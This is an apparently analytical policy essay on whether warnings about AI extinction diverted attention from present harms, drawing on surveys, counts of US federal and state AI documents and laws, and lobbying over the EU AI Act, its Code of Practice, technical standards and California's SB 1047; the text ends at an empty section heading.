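In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and had to pick the most and the least compelling.

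Jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and even among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth out of six. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can distort a theme's score. Mental health, for example, did badly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. But the extinction result fits other evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the statement of May 2023 but stayed very low, and that the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

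Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people say they are worried about losing control of AI when various polls ask about it by itself. In their own survey of five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about jobs. The wording differs between polls, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people worry about both and put jobs first when they have to choose.

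Trippenbach and colleagues regard extinction as a real danger and want a public movement for regulation, but they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They hope that laws prompted by these concerns will include testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks.

Their results make it hard to believe that extinction warnings have captured the public's attention, but an effect on politicians is more plausible. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues that get little public attention. Executives could therefore have had a large effect on officials even if they had little effect on voters.

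### What lawmakers write about

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that a dominant governance agenda can hide harms researchers have already documented. If extinction warnings had done this in the United States, official documents should contain a lot about AI escaping human control and rather little about current harms.

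Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete count in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They looked for 24 kinds of risk in 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency papers. They also noted which documents set out detailed measures against a risk and which only mentioned it. The table gives their figures for nine of the 24 risks.

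| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
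| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis warned about, appears in fewer than 6 per cent of the documents. Privacy appears in 27 per cent, and fraud, a category that also includes fake sexual images, in 23 per cent.

Critics could fairly point out that more federal documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination. That category covers AI that could cause mass harm through weapons, hacking or deception, whether a person misuses it or it acts by itself. So federal documents do give catastrophic harm a good deal of space. But officials have reasons unrelated to AI executives to care about weapons and cyberattacks, and many such catastrophes would fall far short of extinction.

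Extinction warnings do not easily explain why the most neglected topics in the table get so little attention. Jobs and inequality receive about as little as AI with its own goals, so that topic can hardly have crowded them out. Concentration of power receives the least of all. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 23.5 per cent named it among their three greatest concerns for the following five years. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent. Yet only one of 684 federal documents contains detailed measures against concentration of power. Large AI companies have an obvious interest in keeping this subject off the agenda, but the count does not show whether they did so. Hung and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, that it is hard to agree on who should get what.

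Their method has several weaknesses. They gave a bill that died in committee the same weight as a major executive order. They left out general laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection law, which already cover some discrimination and fraud. They used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the documents. Most importantly for the distraction claim, they give one total for the six years, which doesn't show whether the warnings changed anything. That would require comparing documents from before and after the spring of 2023.

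Leach agrees with critics that senators neglected present harms, but she gives a different reason. In the six Senate hearings she analysed, she found that talk of AI's enormous benefits, its inevitability and the rivalry with China drew attention away from those harms. Extinction is not one of her three themes. Altman told the subcommittee that future systems might help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current ones could not. Senator Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. If Leach is right, optimism distracted the senators more than alarm did. But she identified themes by reading passages and did not measure how long anyone spent on each subject. Two of the six hearings were also about present concerns, namely journalism and election deepfakes.

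The British House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### What state legislatures passed

The argument that one risk takes time from another assumes that lawmakers have a fixed amount of time for AI. In American states, that amount has grown quickly. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. The warnings may have contributed to this growth, although ChatGPT would probably have caused much of it anyway.

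Most of the laws that resulted are about present harms. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new state AI laws in the first half of the year. Legislators were most active on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. They introduced more than 100 bills and enacted 14, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled states. Most of these laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human, along with measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. At least six other laws restrict how health insurers use AI.

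Bills on frontier models took up some legislative time. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists them among several kinds of bill that at least a dozen states were considering. But by July only one state legislature, in Illinois, had passed a full frontier safety bill that year. California legislators were considering adding risk assessments before release to the state's chatbot law, which is the kind of spillover that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

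Discrimination is the exception. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado heavily cut back the law it had passed in 2024 to provide such protection. Brennen suggests that an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 may have shaped legislators' choices. The order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over AI laws his administration considered burdensome. It exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres, and legislators were very active on both the following year. Someone who believed that extinction warnings distract from present harms would also have predicted the collapse, but nothing in Brennen's account suggests that a law about extinction took the place of Colorado's.

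Safety and anti-discrimination campaigners have also sometimes benefited from each other's efforts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties for powerful models and also addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and displaced workers. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once believed the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He cited the order as an early example of the two camps helping each other despite being unwilling to work together.

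### Europe's ban on "nudification" apps

The European Union recently acted on a present harm by banning nudification apps outright, while scientists and executives were still warning of catastrophe. These apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Euronews (2026) reported that the EU had previously treated such images mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, and that no single law specifically prohibited them.

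The ban on nudification apps is part of a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The European Parliament then approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

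Under the ban reproduced in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A similar prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, providers may still sell a system if it has adequate technical safeguards against creating such material. The law can therefore reach a general image generator as well as an app made for the purpose.

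The ban came into force just over a year after the Commission's package, so warnings about extinction clearly did not stop European lawmakers from dealing with other problems. There is no evidence that they would have acted sooner without the warnings. But the ban was an easy case because the victims are identifiable, hardly anyone will defend the product in public, and legislators need little technical knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

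Discrimination by hiring software is harder to legislate against, because many employers use such software and want to keep using it. The same package of amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the amendments through Parliament, gave economic reasons. She told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape. Together, the nudification ban and the postponement suggest that the cost to business affects which present harms lawmakers tackle, and both can be explained without extinction warnings.

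### Money and researchers

A foundation that pays for research on runaway AI cannot spend the same money on a study of biased credit scoring. Some critics add that the warnings bring money into the AI industry. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats an argument that wealthy groups in the global North, by framing AI as an existential risk, intensify investment in the digital economy while ignoring actual suffering elsewhere. Investors may well find a technology more impressive when its makers call it dangerous. But ChatGPT's popularity is an obvious explanation for the surge of money that followed it, and nobody seems to have separated that effect from the effect of the warnings.

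The figures for research are better. *Brainrot* counts papers at leading AI conferences by searching their titles and abstracts for keywords. Papers on AI safety rose from about 600 (9 per cent of the total) in 2022 to more than 2,000 (12 per cent) in 2025. Misinformation and factual errors, along with discrimination and hate speech, remained the largest areas throughout, with malicious uses such as weapons and hacking well behind. So researchers did not abandon work on discrimination in the years after the warnings. But the count has no category for loss of control, so it cannot show how fast research on that grew or whom it attracted.

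*Brainrot* also examines the technical documents that companies publish with their models. Companies have covered discrimination in these documents from the start. In the past two years they have given more attention to weapons and cyberattacks, which fits a shift toward catastrophic risk, but they added these subjects without dropping discrimination.

*Brainrot* finds a gap in research on what AI does to its users' minds. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with harm to thinking or mental health. The paper suggests several causes, including a lack of legal pressure, commercial incentives, the difficulty of measuring such harm and industry's hold over academic research. It does not mention extinction warnings. The list of causes rests largely on its two authors' judgement, but industry's hold over research could let companies shape the agenda without warning of extinction, because they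 have the computing power and can offer salaries that universities cannot match.

Figures on funding are scattered. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms. Neither example suggests that funding was falling. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the August grant may reflect priorities from before the extinction warnings, and total funding might have grown faster without them.

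No published series appears to break down spending on AI risks by type of harm across foundations, governments and companies. Nor has anyone tracked how many researchers moved from studying present harms to studying extinction, and whether others replaced them. Even good spending totals would not settle whether extinction work takes money from work on present harms if funding for both were rising. Funders' records of rejected applications would be more useful, because they could show whether projects on present harms were turned down in favor of projects on extinction.

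## Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

Hearings and summits produced few binding rules, but the European Union's AI Act has been law since August 2024. Journalists and campaigners have obtained several of the papers that companies sent to officials about it. A company such as OpenAI makes a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of work, and other companies build the model into products, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether the maker should carry legal duties, or only those who put the model to a particular use, and this question has been disputed throughout the Act's history.

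The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI by use. A few uses are illegal, such as social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. Others count as high-risk, including AI in hiring, education, the courts and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage their risks, check their data and meet standards of accuracy, though most may assess their own compliance. Spam filters and similar products face few or no limits. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, puts the high-risk share at 10 to 15 per cent of all AI.

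A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applications, and its maker may not know how people are using it.

### What OpenAI asked for in private

OpenAI wanted the strictest duties to depend on how an AI system was used. Three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page White Paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME in June 2023, included the document and details from Commission records. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The table compares three of OpenAI's requests with the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

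| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | Parliament's text in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | A separate category of "foundation models", with fewer duties |
| Drop an amendment that made generative AI high-risk if its output could pass for human work | No such amendment |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that have no material effect on decisions |

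Parliament's text described foundation models as powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their makers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted work.

By Dahl's measure this is a very good record, but Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest burden should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for the company's comments. Lawmakers moved to the position that all three companies favored, but the evidence does not show how much OpenAI contributed to that change.

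In public, Altman was asking for more regulation. After proposing his licensing scheme to the US Senate in May 2023, he toured world capitals calling for global rules. In London that month, he said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat, saying the company had no plans to leave.

These positions are compatible, since the White Paper dealt with OpenAI's existing systems and the licence was meant for future ones. Together, though, they would have left OpenAI's current products under light rules. The White Paper also described the company's safeguards at length and appeared to offer them as a reason not to class its systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained to Perrigo that OpenAI boasts about its safety work but objects when anyone proposes making it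 the legal minimum. That objection suggests OpenAI did not simply want the law to codify its existing practice.

Some of the White Paper drew on practical knowledge. OpenAI asked for freedom to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without first going through a long official assessment. A company that sees people break through its safeguards is well placed to know how often it must repair them. However, a Commission source told Perrigo that at the 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Officials came away thinking that the company feared overregulation and its effect on innovation, a concern unrelated to the risk of extinction.

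### France, Germany and Italy change sides

Parliament still had to agree on a text with the member states' governments. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes steady progress in the talks until 9 November 2023. At a meeting that day, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. Taylor Wessing attributes the reversal by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from their own AI companies.

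The most important of these companies were Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that year, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg. Both made foundation models. Fortune (2023) reported that Aleph Alpha had money from SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies, and enthusiastic support from the German government. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister for digital affairs, led Mistral's lobbying.

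The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) made public on 19 November. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, "mandatory self-regulation" meant that companies could choose whether to sign a code of conduct but would have to follow it once they signed. There would be no sanctions at first. Fortune pointed out that the law would then cover ChatGPT as an application but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

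Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the three governments believed the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. OpenAI had made a similar argument about GPT-3. The governments had thus adopted the position of the large American companies, but according to Fortune, they did so to help domestic companies.

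It is hard to say how much persuasion this took. Cédric O's political connections gave Mistral unusually good access, but a government that already wants a national champion in AI has its own reasons to oppose rules that might hold one back. The companies may only have made arguments that ministers were already inclined to accept.

Scientists and campaigners opposed the plan. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, described it as lofty principles with no outside check, and reported that AI experts had written to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause, also campaigned to keep them in, so people worried about catastrophe were opposing what the companies wanted.

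### The line at 10^25 operations

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. It places light duties on most makers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", whose makers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

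The law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for most models at 10^26 operations, which this model would not reach. The Commission may adjust the EU's threshold and may also designate a model below it.

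Computing power is easy to count, but it measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger the model poses. Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to lobby over where it is set. Experts told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to define open source broadly enough to exempt more of them. These changes would have helped companies approaching the threshold and companies that publish their models, as Mistral did, but would have done little for a company whose closed models were far above it.

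Corporate Europe Observatory considers the December deal severely watered down. That is a fair description if the deal is compared with Parliament's text, which required every maker of a foundation model to assess the model's risks. But the three governments had asked for a code that would initially carry no sanctions, whereas the Act allows the Commission to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Mistral and Aleph Alpha won lighter rules but not an exemption. The case for protecting a European champion looked weaker after Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024.

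### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of how a company should test for systemic risk and respect copyright to a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

About 1,000 people and organisations expressed interest in taking part. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations but did not give them equal access. Companies that make general-purpose models attended special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported attendees, and Mistral also attended.

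The other 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. For their own meetings, they submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on one another's questions. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

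The Commission rejected the criticism. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with workshops for only one group. A better defence would have been that the Act itself invites model providers to help draw up the Code and gives civil society and others a supporting role, so the unequal access followed from the law. Providers also knew which tests were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed"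 model developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and had won a Microsoft award in 2024. But insiders said the consultants mostly prepared meetings and summarised comments, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

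### What changed between drafts

Changes to the text are better evidence of influence than attendance at a workshop. The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which companies had to assess, and additional risks, which they only had to consider. In papers for the member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the additional risks, and it was moved there in the third draft.

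One argument for the move was that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much smaller models can also discriminate. But a biased model that thousands of companies build on can spread the same bias through all their products. The final Code names four risks that signatories with the most powerful models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of these count as systemic.

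This outcome gives the distraction claim its best support in the European case, because loss of control stayed compulsory while discrimination did not. Yet Google and Microsoft argued that the draft went beyond the Act and would undermine innovation, not that extinction was more important. Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in Europe. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, likewise warned that the Code would hamper Europe's ability to innovate and grow. A list that put catastrophic risks first made it easier for the companies to get discrimination made optional, but they argued for that change on grounds of regulatory burden.

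The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. An earlier draft required companies to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they got from others, but the third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. Someone who worked on the negotiations on behalf of a non-profit said the industry resisted the copyright provisions far more strongly than outside testing.

Companies could press hard because the Code was voluntary and officials needed them to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that Meta would not sign without significant changes. The US government also sent a letter of protest. Dawn reported in July 2025 that EU officials denied weakening the Code under industry pressure, but the drafts make it hard to accept that companies had no effect.

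The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, but are not automatically presumed to comply with the Act.

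Environmental harm also got weak treatment. In *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the Ombudsman about an exemption in the Code for companies that lack data on energy use. He said the exemption violated the Act's binding text. The Ombudsman closed an inquiry on the subject in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

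### Who writes the technical standards

Companies that sell high-risk systems rely on technical standards instead of the Code. The Act requires these systems to be accurate and to keep risks to health, safety and fundamental rights at an acceptable level, but it does not specify how much bias is acceptable. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Their joint committee on AI drafts a standard, and the Commission reviews it and, if it approves, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

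Europe has long used this method for toys and medical devices, but the AI Act is the first law to use it for fundamental rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step for detecting bias and still sell a harmful system.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each and Amazon had two. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200. It may also overrepresent people whose employers encourage them to advertise their work.

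The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. Two months earlier, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied the majority. The questionnaire may be better evidence, but its result depends partly on who answered it and who counts as independent. The Commission was overseeing the rules these experts wrote for companies, but it said it held no official statistics or documents showing who employed the experts.

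National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office, so a headcount would not settle how much influence companies have. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". An official on one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. Companies can pay staff to do this for years, whereas the European Trade Union Confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, including AI. Smaller interests still had some power. An association of small businesses led the group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

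The clearest test of corporate influence was a dispute over an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. American technology companies wanted to use it for the Act's rules on quality management, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. It defines risk as risk to the organisation, which would let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. The Commission judged it unsuitable and the European committee started a new text, but the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year.

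The Commission defended industry's "central" role in setting standards by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Those are good reasons to involve engineers, but they don't justify letting the engineers' employers decide how much discrimination is acceptable, which is not an engineering question. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that Karen Yeung and a colleague proposed that the Commission itself preside over standards that attract serious political disagreement.

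Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the secrecy and the balance of membership. On 25 November, the Ombudsman found that there had been no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later, the Ombudsman called for more openness in how the organisations develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

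### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the same package of amendments that banned nudification apps. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure now has until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI inside products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

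Pressure for a delay had been building for more than a year. In its letter about the Code, the US government had also pushed for a pause in applying the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. Earlier that year Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted that both technology businesses and their customers wanted the delay. The Commission said it would not happen at that time, according to the same article, but proposed it four months later.

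The official reasons for waiting were practical. The law firm CMS lists late standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Without standards, a company would have to work out for itself what "acceptable" risk means and hope that a regulator agreed. Large companies can pay lawyers to do that, but small ones would struggle, so the case for waiting had some merit.

The Commission had another option, because the Act lets it write its own specifications if standards are late or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was worried about the delay but had no plans to use this power, and might issue guidance instead. Companies had also contributed to the delay through the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose to keep the work at international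 level, where they were stronger. They offered no proof, and a committee trying to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements for the first time might well have been late anyway.

Some of the pressure came from manufacturers and governments rather than AI model makers. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes an exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The politicians who favoured the Omnibus, such as Arba Kokalari, spoke about simplification and red tape.

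From the White Paper of 2022 to the Omnibus, the companies gained influence by arguing, along with their allies, that rules would burden companies, slow innovation and leave Europe behind. These arguments about cost and competitiveness persuaded governments that already wanted more investment and growth. Fear of catastrophe mainly affected the duties for the most powerful models, which several companies tried to narrow. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave the models to a voluntary code. By December 2026 makers of the models had binding duties, while most of the rules for high-risk applications would not apply for at least another year.

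## State safety laws in California and New York

SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk, which was one of many subjects in the European Union's AI Act. In May 2023, Altman had asked the US Senate for licences, safety tests before release and independent audits. Wiener's bill included tests and audits but no licence, so the companies' reactions to it show how much of this regulation they wanted in practice.

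### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Its computing threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. A model with 400 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

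According to a later analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against intruders, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help to cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required an outside audit every year from 2026.

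If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred.

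SB 1047 also dealt with who should pay after a catastrophe. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the misuse. Anthropic (2024) argued in a letter to the Assembly that AI is different, because a company can train a model to refuse to help. Under the amended bill, a developer could share liability for a foreseeable misuse, and courts would consider the quality of its safety protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

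### Where the companies stood

OpenAI (2024) and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent their objections to Wiener in August 2024. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's letter, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* gives the positions Google and Meta registered with the legislature. Musk gave his view in a post reported by Fortune (2024).

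| Company or person | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | The federal government should regulate frontier models |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | California would become one of the world's least favourable places for AI |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" | The bill relied on testing standards that did not exist and would discourage open-source release |
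| Anthropic | Would support if amended (July), then thought it probably worth having (August) | The risk was real, but the first text was too prescriptive |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | The bill would burden start-ups and help China catch up |
| Elon Musk | Supported | AI poses a risk to the public |

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement, but only Amodei's company came close to supporting the bill. Musk supported it even though it would have applied to the large models he was building, but it would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

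OpenAI's position did not strictly contradict Altman's testimony, because he had asked Congress, not California, for a licensing requirement. But the three federal bills OpenAI endorsed in its letter were much milder than that. OpenAI said they would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected mostly to who would enforce the rules.

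OpenAI also suggested that states could instead legislate on issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. It was steering California towards laws on present harms and away from laws on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what critics who make the distraction claim would expect.

Fortune (2024) reported that some people suspected the bill served regulatory capture. Andreessen Horowitz, which owned a stake in OpenAI, argued that the bill's paperwork would favour big technology companies with "armies of lawyers". But Transformer found that none of those companies publicly supported the bill, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and even Anthropic either lobbied against it or belonged to trade associations that did.

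The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training one model, not to a company's total funding. The firm confused the two when it cited the many start-ups that had raised well over that amount as evidence that the bill would cover start-ups. Its objection about modified models was stronger, because under the version it criticised, anyone who altered a covered model, even slightly, might have acquired duties. The August amendments exempted fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that cost less than $10 million, a figure close to one Anthropic had proposed.

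Start-ups outside the bill's scope could still have suffered if Meta had stopped giving away its Llama models. Meta argued that developers would hesitate to publish a model if the law held them responsible for everything others did with it. This is the industry's most serious objection, because a company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener answered that the bill did not ban open-source release. That was true, but developers would still have risked liability.

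### What Anthropic asked for and got

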